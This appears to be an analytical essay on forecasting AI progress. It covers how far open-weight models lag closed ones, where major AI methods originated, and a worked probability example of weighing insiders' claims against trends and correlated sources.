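A developer can accidentally train a model on public benchmark questions, because copies circulate online, or can build practice tasks that closely resemble them. Either would raise the model's score more than its general ability. Both are harder with private questions, so the longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that open-weight developers gain more than closed labs do from familiarity with the public ones. The lag on real work could be longer still, because the big closed labs have more paying customers and more feedback from them, though the 17-benchmark comparison describes this as speculation.

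Private tests can also make open-weight models look further behind than they are, so eight to ten months may be somewhat too long. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty set-up can lower a model's score without the testers noticing. Closed labs have also had some access to supposedly private tests, as OpenAI did with part of FrontierMath.

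Distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes the lag harder to interpret. Suppose a developer sends a million difficult questions to a closed model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Its model may soon match the closed model on questions of that kind, even though the developer has not worked out how to produce such answers independently. A short lag would then show that the closed model was easy to copy, and the lag could grow if the closed lab stopped the copying. ChinaTalk discussed technical defences against distillation with Amodei in early 2025.

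Amodei takes no position in his essay on reports that DeepSeek had distilled Western models. Whether it did matters a great deal for forecasting who will reach a new capability first, because a developer that depends on copying has to wait for someone else to get there. It hardly matters to a government worried about who can use a capability, since anyone can download the model either way.

### Is the gap closing?

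Estimates from 2026 mostly put the lag at several months but disagree about whether it is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with three in its earlier estimate. Scores for single models have wide margins of error. Epoch gave Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in April 2026, a score of 151.6, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi K2.6. Based on that range alone, Kimi K2.6 could have been eight months behind the frontier or level with it. The four-month average is more reliable than this range suggests, because the models' errors are probably related and averaging over many releases reduces the error.

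Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's time horizons to estimate that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. Mozilla, which campaigns for open source, estimates that closed models' horizons double every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means that the best closed model can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as the best open-weight model can. If the best closed model has a horizon of 12 hours, the best open-weight model's would be about seven hours. Mozilla also finds that open-weight models' horizons are doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends held, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months, but a few new results could change either doubling time.

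*How far behind is open-source AI?* also finds a shrinking gap. On Artificial Analysis's main index, the lag peaked at 9.8 months with V3, which only matched Claude 3 Opus, and had fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. The 17-benchmark comparison found almost the opposite, with the gap smallest when R1 came out, only a month after V3. The two findings can be reconciled because V3 was an ordinary language model released when OpenAI was already selling a reasoning model, and R1 was DeepSeek's own reasoning model. The gap therefore appears to shrink if the trend starts at V3 and to grow if it starts at R1.

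Cloutier and colleagues make the boldest claim, that open-weight models catch up about twice as fast in each new era. An era begins when a closed lab releases a new kind of model, which others then work out how to reproduce. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1, the model that began the reasoning era. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and open-weight models took six months to pass it. If GPT-5.2 marks the start of the era, the catch-up time fell by less than a third. Two or three eras, with boundaries chosen afterwards, are weak evidence of a trend.

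### Kimi, Ergo and the position in December 2026

Raschka's comparison is the most recent. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Progress Index with 368 points. The index keeps a common scale over time.

| Leading open-weight model | Score | Lag when weights came out | Lag on December 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, China) | 337 | 64 days | 93 days |
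| Ergo (Amazon, US) | 323 | 175 days | 177 days |

Kimi's lag grew by 29 days because 29 days had passed since its release. An open-weight model's lag is smallest at release and grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

The table also shows that America's best open-weight model is now almost three months behind China's, which few people would have predicted in 2023. In Lambert's timeline of important open-weight models, the four from 2023 all came from Meta or the French company Mistral. Of the ten from January 2025 to August 2026, nine are Chinese, and the exception is OpenAI's gpt-oss. A forecaster who asked Meta's staff in 2023 where open-weight models were heading would have been talking to leaders of the field, but would probably have failed to predict that China would take the lead.

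Raschka warns that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic finished training its Mythos model up to 114 days before releasing Fable 5. If Anthropic also waited 114 days to release Fable 5.1, the model that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched, Kimi's 64-day lag would become 178 days. Moonshot presumably also had its model for a while before publishing it, so the true lag is probably between the two.

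### A bad misjudgment and a surviving lead

There is a strong case that insiders and officials overestimated the gap. They said it was two or three years, but by the time of R1 it was between four and ten months on most measures. A government that expected to have two years before a dangerous capability in a closed lab became available to everyone would have had less than one. Insiders and officials could have avoided the error, since the papers and models were public.

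But none of these people had said which company would be first to build a reasoning model, and a forecast that named OpenAI would have been right, since DeepSeek's model came after o1. Nearly two years later, the best closed models still lead on every broad index here. The one partial exception is Cloutier and colleagues' own tests, where Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5, although their staff still preferred Fable for daily work. Interconnects, Nathan Lambert's newsletter, describes open-weight models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

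DeepSeek therefore supports a narrower criticism of insiders than people often draw from it. American lab leaders were a poor source on how closely others were following them, but their companies did stay ahead. They were wrong about who would make near-frontier ability cheap and downloadable, which may matter more for export controls or plans against misuse than which companies lead.

Insiders seem to have learned from DeepSeek. At Davos in 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said Chinese companies were about six months behind, according to eWeek's *Anthropic CEO*. His estimate is within the range of the measurements, which were public by then. The next change in the gap is harder to check against public data. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert suggests that closed labs could pull away by training their models directly on feedback from users, and argues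 that the long-term gap depends more on money than on ability. Employees of the closed labs will know first whether that method works, but they may again be poor sources on how soon others will copy it.

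## Where major new AI methods came from

With R1, DeepSeek reproduced a method that OpenAI had already used in a product. Relying on the leading labs is riskier when the method changes, because they may not know about the new one or may have tried it and given up. Eight well-known advances since 2012 illustrate how much a forecaster could have learned from the labs that were leading at the time.

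### An image contest and a protein contest

AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, won the 2012 image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. It learned which visual patterns to look for from about 1.2 million labelled photographs, while most of its rivals relied on features that researchers had designed by hand. Geoffrey Hinton, who led the Toronto group, was an outsider in computer vision, where few researchers took neural networks seriously. Interviewing the contest's earlier winners would not have led a forecaster to Toronto. People in neighbouring fields might have helped, since a Swiss group had won a traffic-sign contest with a similar network in 2011, and Google, IBM and Microsoft were adopting neural networks for speech recognition.

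Biologists had a similar surprise six years later, when DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018 with AlphaFold. Proteins are chains of small molecules that fold into complicated shapes, and research groups compete to predict those shapes at CASP every two years. AlphaFold used a neural network to predict the distances between pairs of positions in the chain, as Senior, Evans and colleagues describe in *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks*. The network drew on related proteins, in which positions that mutate together tend to be close together in the folded shape. A simple optimisation then adjusted the shape to fit the predicted distances.

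In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, a blog post about the contest, an academic who competed against DeepMind recalls a colleague asking, "What just happened?" Most academics there felt the same. On the hardest proteins, AlphaFold made about 1.8 times as much progress as the recent average for one contest. That is 3.6 years of progress in two years, which AI Impacts' method counts as a discontinuity of only about 1.6 years. The academics were much further off about who would win than about the amount of progress. Some had expected the winner to be Jinbo Xu, who had published a similar idea a few weeks earlier, rather than a team of about ten people from an AI company.

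The blog post argues that two academic groups together knew enough to build something that might have rivalled AlphaFold. Xu's group predicted distances, and Yang Zhang's group had a better way of folding the protein. But research groups kept their discoveries secret until each contest was over, so a forecaster who relied on the field's leaders would have been talking to people who didn't know what other groups were doing.

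DeepMind was already a leader in AI, so it was an outsider only in biology. Its staff could have told a forecaster about AlphaFold early, but even they learned late how well the simplest version worked, and they switched to it only halfway through the contest. The blog post also extended the new trend and suggested that the problem of predicting a protein's overall shape might be solved in about four years, though its author saw no real reason to expect the trend to hold. It took two years. IUCr's *DeepMind and CASP14* reports that in 2020 a new version of AlphaFold scored above 90 out of 100 on about two thirds of the proteins, which means its errors were about as small as those in laboratory measurements.

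### From the transformer to o1

Google was a leader in language research when its researchers published the transformer in June 2017. A transformer processes a whole passage at once and learns how much each word should draw on the others, while LSTMs, the networks it replaced, read one word after another. The experiments took little compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, notes that Google's team used one machine with eight chips. By Barnett's figures, the machine was less than a tenth as fast as a single H100, the Nvidia chip that AI companies later bought in huge numbers.

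Google published the transformer openly, but its importance was hard to see at first, and someone who had tried it only on a small computer would have badly underestimated it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small transformers and LSTMs and found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They extrapolate to about 77 times for the larger models of 2017.

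Google invented the transformer, but OpenAI made the best use of it. In 2018 OpenAI trained a transformer to predict the next word in large amounts of text, and in 2020 it did the same with GPT-3, which differed mainly in being much larger, with 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 could translate or answer questions after seeing a few examples, without separate training for each task. OpenAI was well known by then but far smaller than Google. A forecaster who assumed that the transformer's inventor would also make the best use of it would have made an origin error.

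Listening to insiders would have helped forecasters in the case of GPT-3. Four months before its release, OpenAI researchers published scaling laws that predicted steady improvement as models grew. Bigger models did perform better, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that DeepMind's later Chinchilla correction to the scaling laws gave a further gain equivalent to a 3.7-fold increase in computing power.

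OpenAI was clearly a leader with o1, which used reinforcement learning to reward long chains of reasoning that led to good answers. OpenAI's staff knew about the method ten months before the public did, but the company only hinted at it publicly. OpenAI had published research on step-by-step mathematical reasoning in 2023, and reporters had heard of a project called Q*, but outsiders could not tell how well it worked. Trusting insiders would have helped forecasters only if the insiders were willing to tell them what they knew.

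### Seven million parameters

Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns one grid into the other, then apply it to a new grid. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) presented a network with 7 million parameters that scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Most large language models did worse, including R1, which has almost 100,000 times as many parameters.

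The network starts with a guess at the answer and a set of numbers that serve as working notes, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on that year's ARC-AGI competition. It revises the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this process up to 16 times. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) reports that an earlier network of this kind, with 27 million parameters, scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, and says the result challenged the belief that reasoning requires massive scale.

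Jolicoeur-Martineau worked at the Montréal AI lab of Samsung, a giant company but not a frontier lab. Statements from OpenAI or Anthropic would probably not have led anyone to this work. But a forecast that missed it would not have suffered much, because large models soon did far better on the same tests. In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, as Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2*. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The small network never led on ARC-AGI-1, because in December 2024 ARC Prize had announced a score of about 76% for a preview of o3.

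The large models can also write software and answer questions, while the small network solves only the kinds of puzzle it was trained on. Its main attraction is that it is cheap to run. Researchers are still working on the idea, and *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (November 2026) cites about a dozen related papers.

### The proofs of 2026

The collection OpenAI released on October 6 contained 372 mathematical results. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026), a theoretical computer scientist, singles out a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, getting even slightly closer to the best answer than standard methods do is NP-hard, which roughly means that no fast method is likely to exist. Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson and had worked towards a proof for years, told him that the paper with the proof was almost impossible to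 read without AI help and relied on a "completely new bizarre code".

In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The day after the announcement, independent mathematicians said that several checking programs had confirmed the proof.

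Both companies were leaders, but they had publicly revealed only part of what was coming. Altman, for instance, had spoken only of small discoveries for 2026. Employees who had watched the internal models must have known much more by the summer.

It is harder to say whether the proofs came from a new method or just from stronger models. Mathematicians had used software to check proofs for decades, and language models had been getting better at mathematics for years. But by 2026, models could work on one problem for days, sometimes as dozens of copies, and write an argument that software could check before any human understood it. Anyone extrapolating from exam scores would have been measuring a different activity.

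### Whether Physical Superintelligence is an outsider

Two weeks before the Riemann announcement, a start-up called Physical Superintelligence published a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how many times a computer has to read its input to answer a yes-or-no question about it. If a quantum computer reads its input T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits of the input, with a degree of at most 2T. The conjecture says that if the value of such a polynomial varies noticeably, at least one bit has a sizeable influence on it, however many bits there are. Physical Superintelligence's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives this example with four bits:

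f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

A bit's influence is the average squared change in f when the bit flips. Flipping bit 4 always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Bits 1 and 2 have an influence of 0.02 each, and bit 3 has 0.01. An ordinary computer can keep reading the most influential remaining bit until the rest hardly matter. For most inputs, it can therefore predict the quantum computer's answer without reading exponentially more bits.

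Physical Superintelligence ran its own research system on a non-public Anthropic model and had a complete proof on the third day. Semafor's *Startup launches AI physics lab to maximize data center efficiency* (2026) had reported the company's public launch, with $58 million in funding, two months earlier. Its investors include people affiliated with OpenAI and Nvidia, according to Pulse 2.0's *Physical Superintelligence Raises $58 Million Seed To Build AI Physics Lab*.

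The company is an outsider in that it is small, new and independent of Anthropic, whose model it used. But the people who ran the model were insiders in that they had access to Anthropic's unpublished work. Anthropic could also have stopped the project by withdrawing access. A forecaster with good sources at Anthropic might have known how strong the model was without knowing that a start-up was using it on this problem.

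Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, writes that he doesn't know what the start-up's research system added, which makes it hard to judge how much credit the start-up deserves. He was surprised that OpenAI's October collection did not include the conjecture, since he assumes OpenAI tried to prove it. If OpenAI did try and fail, the start-up may have succeeded because of its system, Anthropic's model, or luck. Running the system on a public model, and the Anthropic model without the system, would help to separate these explanations.

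Four people at Stanford had settled a special case of the conjecture in August, and Aaronson thinks humans would very likely have proved the full conjecture given some more years. A forecaster who talked to specialists would have learned that people were making progress, but not that an AI would prove it by November.

### Eight famous cases

| Advance | Made by | Position at the time | Who was surprised | Would leaders' statements have revealed it? |
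|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | University of Toronto | Outsider in computer vision | Most vision researchers | No |
| Transformer, 2017 | Google | Leader | Few people at first | Yes, in a published paper |
| AlphaFold, 2018 | DeepMind | Leader in AI, outsider in biology | Most protein researchers | Not those of leading biologists |
| GPT-3, 2020 | OpenAI | Challenger to Google | Many language researchers | OpenAI's would, Google's would not |
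| o1, 2024 | OpenAI | Leader | Most people outside OpenAI | Only in hints |
| Small recursive networks, 2025 | Samsung's Montréal lab | Outsider | People who thought reasoning needed huge models | No |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's proofs, 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Leaders | Most forecasters | Only in part |
| Aaronson-Ambainis proof, 2026 | Physical Superintelligence, with Anthropic's model | Start-up with inside access | Probably few people after October | No |

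The table includes only advances that became famous, so its counts are not rates. It leaves out outsiders' failed methods and the many small improvements that labs make every month, which hardly anyone remembers. The last column also depends on the choice of leaders. AlphaFold would have surprised someone who asked biologists but not someone with friends at DeepMind, and asking people at Google about language models in 2019 would have given a different picture from asking people at OpenAI.

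### Does the cost of computing shut outsiders out?

Alex Krizhevsky, Hinton's student, trained AlexNet on two gaming graphics cards. Nobody could train a frontier model that way today, and some researchers argue that the price of computing now confines frontier advances to a few large companies. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested this on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They split each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, into four parts:

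log-odds of the score = training compute + shared progress + developer + individual model

Mertens and colleagues separate the effect of computing power from shared progress, meaning better methods that spread to all developers, and from each developer's own advantages, such as private techniques or better data. A tenfold increase in computing power adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a score, enough to raise it from 50% to 69%. The computing power behind the top-scoring models grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, which adds about 2.9. Shared progress added only about 0.7, the same as a 7.5-fold increase in computing power. They conclude that computing power explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier.

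Universities can't afford much large-scale training. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) found that industry-only teams trained about 81% of large-scale models in 2022. Many academics have also left for industry, and *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites an estimate that 70% of new AI PhDs go straight there.

The 80 to 90% figure probably overstates the contribution of computing power, because some methods are valuable for making that power more useful. A company with 5,000 times as much computing power but only LSTMs would have gained much less. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, and the value of both grows with scale. Mertens and colleagues also calculated computing power from a model's size and the amount of text it learned from, which leaves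 out most of what reinforcement learning adds. But this criticism doesn't strengthen the case for outsiders much, because if the best ideas help mainly at large scale, the companies with the most computing power benefit most and can see the benefit first.

The main reply is that developing a new method can take little compute, even if training a frontier model takes a lot. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations that went into two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half needed no more than eight H100 GPUs to develop, and about half needed no more total compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. These compute figures are underestimates because papers seldom report failed experiments. The list also leaves out any innovations that closed labs haven't published.

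Companies still produced 29 of the 36 ideas that took little compute to test, and universities produced the other seven. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) suggests one reason, which is that a rich lab can test far more ideas on small models than a poor one can. Not all of the 29 came from frontier labs, though. Rotary position embedding, a way of keeping track of word order that both models use, came from a Chinese company in 2021. Academics contributed FlashAttention, which speeds up a transformer's most computationally demanding step without changing the result.

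Developing new methods with little computing power also seems to be getting harder. Barnett found that, among innovations that needed significant computing, the amount needed grew about 2.5-fold a year and the necessary hardware about 2.1-fold. On the hardware trend, the typical innovation of 2028 would need around 1,000 H100s. A university could rent that many for a short time but could not easily afford years of failed experiments on them.

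Outsiders can therefore start a change of method more easily than they can finish one. Even the Toronto team soon became insiders, when Google bought their start-up in 2013. If this happens again, lab staff will be poor sources on a new method in the year or two before their employer adopts it, and good sources after that.

### World models and other bets

Some researchers think the next change of method will replace language models with world models. A world model learns to predict how a scene or a physical system will change, including in response to actions, rather than which word comes next. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI researcher, argues that a machine can't learn how the physical world works from text alone. In 2025 his group at Meta trained a world model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, then on 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan simple movements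 for robot arms, such as picking up an object and putting it down, in laboratories that did not appear in its training data. It is still far from rivaling language models at most of what people use them for.

Start-ups make bigger claims. *How a Chinese physical AI start-up's new paradigm bypasses US road maps* (Feng, 2026) describes Fysics AI, a Shanghai company that says its world model obeys the laws of physics. *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus* (AsiaOne, 2026) covers Accelerated Understanding, a San Francisco company that says it has developed a different type of AI model that can take in and produce more information than one computer might be able to handle. Both descriptions come from the companies, which have as much reason to exaggerate as any frontier lab.

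Google DeepMind also builds world models, so their success would not necessarily be a success for outsiders. A forecaster who wants early warning could pick a physical task, such as clearing a table in an unfamiliar room, and check every few months which kind of model does it best and who made it.

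## One forecast worked through under each of the four views

Officials often have to commit to a plan a year or more ahead, so they need forecasts as well as regular tests that show who makes the best model today. The following example, including its probabilities, is invented to show how much the four views about insiders can change a forecast. A government agency has a private test of 50 tasks, each requiring a model to break into a replica of an electricity company's control network. The best model so far completes 22. The agency wants to know whether any model will complete 40 within 12 months, because it plans to give electricity companies until month 18 to replace their most vulnerable equipment.

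### Starting from the trend

The agency has tested the leading models every three months, whoever made them. A line through all its results gives a 10% chance of reaching 40 tasks in time. A line through only the past year, when progress was faster, gives 50%. The analysts can't tell which pace will last, so they weight the two equally:

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 50% = 30%

A forecaster who follows trends and ignores who is speaking would stop at 30%. Anyone with the test results can repeat the calculation, and an executive's claims can't raise the number. But neither line gives 30%, so the figure leaves open which line is the better guide, and a lab employee might know. An employee who knew why progress had sped up, and whether the faster pace would continue, could move the agency most of the way to 10% or 50% without knowing anything about electricity networks.

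### Trusting an internal measurement

The agency then learns that an unreleased model did well on a similar test at a frontier lab. Suppose the lab would get a good result 80% of the time if some model is going to reach the target within 12 months, and 10% of the time if none is. In 1,000 situations like this one, some model reaches the target in 300, and the lab gets a good result in 240 of those. No model reaches the target in the other 700, but the lab still gets a good result in 70 of them. A model therefore reaches the target in 240 of the 310 situations with a good result, or 77%.

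Odds make the same calculation quicker. A 30% chance means odds of 3 to 7, and the likelihood ratio is 80% divided by 10%, or 8:

3/7 × 8 = 24/7, and 24 / (24 + 7) = 77%

A bad result would have been just as useful. It would have lowered the forecast from 30% to 9%, because the lab would get a bad result 20% of the time if the capability is coming and 90% of the time if it isn't.

The agency also has to ask why it heard about the result. Suppose the lab ran three independent tests and would have mentioned any that went well. At least one would go well 99% of the time if the capability is coming, and 27% of the time if it isn't. The likelihood ratio then falls from 8 to 3.7, and the forecast from 77% to 61%. The forecast also depends heavily on the false alarm rate, which outsiders know very little about. Even if the lab ran only one test, a false alarm rate of 30% instead of 10% would lower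 the forecast from 77% to 53%.

### Discounting a public prediction

Suppose instead that the agency has no internal measurement, only a speech in which a lab's chief executive predicts that AI will manage such attacks within a year. The executive would say this 90% of the time if it is true and 60% of the time if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 1.5:

3/7 × 1.5 = 9/14, and 9 / (9 + 14) = 39%

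The speech adds only nine points because the executive would so often have given it anyway, perhaps quite sincerely.

Even a heavily discounted prediction would lower the forecast below 30% only if the executive were more likely to make it when it was false than when it was true. That could happen if, for example, labs boast most when their research is going badly, but a forecaster would need evidence for it. The forecast would fall to 10%, however, if a reporter asked the executive directly and the executive declined to make the prediction, because someone so ready to make predictions would rarely decline to make one that was about to come true.

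The 60% is a guess, and a record of past predictions would be a better basis for it. Todd, for instance, found that what lab leaders promised in six months took six to 18 months, so a capability promised in six months could arrive before or after the agency's 12-month limit.

### Adding an outsider

A forecaster who thinks insiders overlook rivals might accept 39% as the labs' chance and add a separate 10% chance that somebody else succeeds. If the two are independent, the chance that everyone fails is the product of the two chances of failure:

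0.61 × 0.90 = 0.55, so the chance that someone succeeds is 45%

Adding 10 to 39 would double-count the cases in which both a lab and the outsider succeed. Assuming independence is questionable, though, because outsiders use the same chips and published research as the labs. The total would stay at 39% if the outsider could succeed only when a lab did too, and would be 49% if it could succeed only when the labs failed.

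The agency's trend also includes the best models from any developer, so it already reflects outsiders' past contributions. The extra 10% should therefore cover only what a trend line would miss, such as a new method that needs far less computing power.

| View | Evidence added to the trend | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Trust insiders | Internal measurement, likelihood ratio 8 | 77% |
| Discount insiders | Public prediction, likelihood ratio 1.5 | 39% |
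| Look past insiders | The same prediction, plus a 10% chance for an outsider | 45% |
| Follow trends | None | 30% |

The range is wide, but much of it comes from the evidence rather than from attitudes to insiders. People who disagree about how far to trust insiders can still agree that a careful internal measurement is stronger evidence than an executive's speech. The outsider also matters less as the labs' chance rises. Starting from 77%, the same 10% would lift the forecast only to 80%.

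### Who could use the model by month 18

The agency's deadline depends less on whether a capable model exists than on whether attackers can get one. Suppose a lab succeeds at month 12 and keeps its model closed. If open-weight models lag by 4 to 6 months, as researchers measured on public benchmarks, anyone could download an equivalent between months 16 and 18. If the lag is 8 to 10 months, as measured on private benchmarks, that would happen between months 20 and 22.

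In the first case, attackers could have the model up to two months before the last electricity company replaces its equipment. In the second, every company finishes at least two months before attackers could have the model. An outsider who published the weights of a successful model at month 12 would leave the companies exposed for six months.

Counting back from month 18 shows that the agency asked a slightly wrong question. For an open-weight model to arrive by then, a lab has to succeed by month 12 to 14 if the lag is short, or by month 8 to 10 if it is long. If the chance of success in any month stays constant, the chance of success by month m follows from the 12-month forecast, P:

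1 − (1 − P)^(m/12)

For the trend forecast, the chance by month 8 is 1 − 0.7^(8/12), or 21%. The table gives the chance that an open-weight model reaches the target by month 18, assuming that a successful outsider publishes its weights immediately.

| View | Any model by month 12 | Open-weight by month 18, lag of 8 to 10 months | Open-weight by month 18, lag of 4 to 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust insiders | 77% | 63 to 71% | 77 to 82% |
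| Discount insiders | 39% | 28 to 34% | 39 to 44% |
| Look past insiders | 45% | 39 to 44% | 48 to 52% |
| Follow trends | 30% | 21 to 26% | 30 to 34% |

The outsider added six points to the original forecast but adds about ten to this one if the lag is long. A forecaster who asks only whether any model will succeed can therefore underrate outsiders. For simplicity, the calculation assumes the same chance of success every month. If scores climb steadily, success is more likely late in the year, and the figures for the longer lag are somewhat too high.

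The agency could move its deadline to month 15, which would cover every case here except the early outsider, but the work would be rushed and more expensive. It could also order cheaper emergency measures that would begin as soon as any model passes the test. But the agency would first have to hear about the pass, and a lab that kept it private for two months would use up half of a four-month warning.

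### Why five insiders are not five witnesses

The agency might try to improve on one executive's speech by interviewing five lab employees. Suppose all five make the same prediction, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Multiplying the five ratios gives 7.6, which would raise the forecast from 30% to 76%, almost as high as the internal measurement raised it.

That would be right only if the five made their mistakes independently. But they use similar methods, hear the same rumours and went through the same selection, and some of them may simply be repeating a colleague. A standard formula estimates how many independent sources they are worth:

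effective number of sources = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of sources and r is the correlation between any two sources' errors, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always move together. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling.

The formula comes from comparing the variances of averages. If each source's error has variance v, the average of n independent sources has variance v/n. If the errors have correlation r, the variance is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, because averaging reduces only the part of the error that the sources don't share. The effective number is how many independent sources would give an equally accurate average. Five sources with a correlation of 0.7 count as 5/3.8, or about 1.3, independent sources.

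| Correlation | 5 sources | 20 sources | 100 sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

At a correlation of 0.7, interviewing another 95 employees would add almost no information. Adding one equally accurate source whose errors are unrelated to those of the first five would raise the effective number of sources from 1.3 to 1.8.

The calculation assumes that all sources are equally accurate, that every pair has the same correlation, and that the forecaster takes a simple average. But two engineers on one team probably share more errors than two engineers at rival labs. Nobody seems to have measured the correlation for lab insiders, so 0.7 is only an illustration. The formula also leaves out any constant bias. If all five employees expect every capability six months too early, their average will also be six months too early, however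 low the correlation.

The formula applies to averages of numerical estimates, but it also gives a rough correction for the interviews. Counting the five employees as 1.3 witnesses gives a combined likelihood ratio of 1.5^1.3, or about 1.7, which lowers the forecast from 76% to 42%. If the executive's speech was based on the internal measurement, the agency shouldn't multiply the likelihood ratios for the two either, because the speech adds no evidence beyond the measurement.

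Choosing more senior sources doesn't solve the problem. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would answer sets of questions. The experts largely agreed about who would do well, but their rankings predicted actual performance poorly. Burgman and colleagues recommend drawing on broadly defined groups of experts. Variety alone isn't enough either, because a source who knows nothing about AI may make errors that are independent but very large. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), a test of AI forecasters on 113 Metaculus questions, the best combinations had members that were both accurate and different from one another.

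### Three AI models with the same errors

Forecasters who turn to AI models for a second opinion face the same problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no Metaculus questions whose answers were already known. Spiro calculated each error by subtracting 1 from the probability if the event had happened and 0 if it had not. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, although the three models came from different companies. Some of the answers had probably been in the models' training data, but the correlation was still 0.78 after the suspicious questions were removed.

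Spiro puts the effective number of models at about 1.3, while the formula gives 3/2.54, or about 1.2. Either way, using all three is barely better than using one. All three also overestimated the probability of events, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and combining them would not remove that shared bias.

The models' errors can be highly correlated even if the models share no mistaken belief. Two people who have never met but both say 50% before every coin toss have perfectly correlated errors, because they miss each outcome by the same amount in the same direction. Some of the 0.77 must come from events that were hard for anyone to foresee. Consulting more forecasters of the same kind would not help with those events either, so the practical advice still holds, but the correlation is not enough to establish Spiro's description of the models as "a single oracle with noise".

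Correlated errors can even make a group's majority answer less accurate than its best member's. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong answer, so that answer sometimes won the vote. These were exam questions rather than forecasts, but a forecaster who follows the majority view among lab employees could miss a correct minority in the same way.

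Spiro also tested whether AI models had already influenced human forecasters, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Spiro compared the site's combined forecast from before that month with the first one from February 2023 or later. The human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20, but they also moved towards the actual outcomes, as forecasts should when news comes in. After accounting for that, Spiro detected no influence from the models.

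This is weak evidence that there was no effect. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and in February 2023 few forecasters can have been relying on a two-month-old chatbot. Metaculus users were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models' forecasts.

Spiro's last comparison suggests the influence may instead have gone from people to the models. Before ChatGPT, the human forecasters' errors already varied by topic in much the same way as the models' errors, and both overestimated the chance of technological events by about 25 percentage points. Spiro concludes that the models learned these biases from what people had written. The comparison covers only five topics, with 16 technology questions from the earlier period, so the match could be partly luck. If Spiro is right, a forecaster who asks a chatbot when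 AI will reach some capability may get the predictions lab leaders have given the press.

### What Musk said about Grok

A single insider's statements can also differ greatly in value. On November 10, 2026, Elon Musk said his company's unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, 2026). He also predicted that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months.

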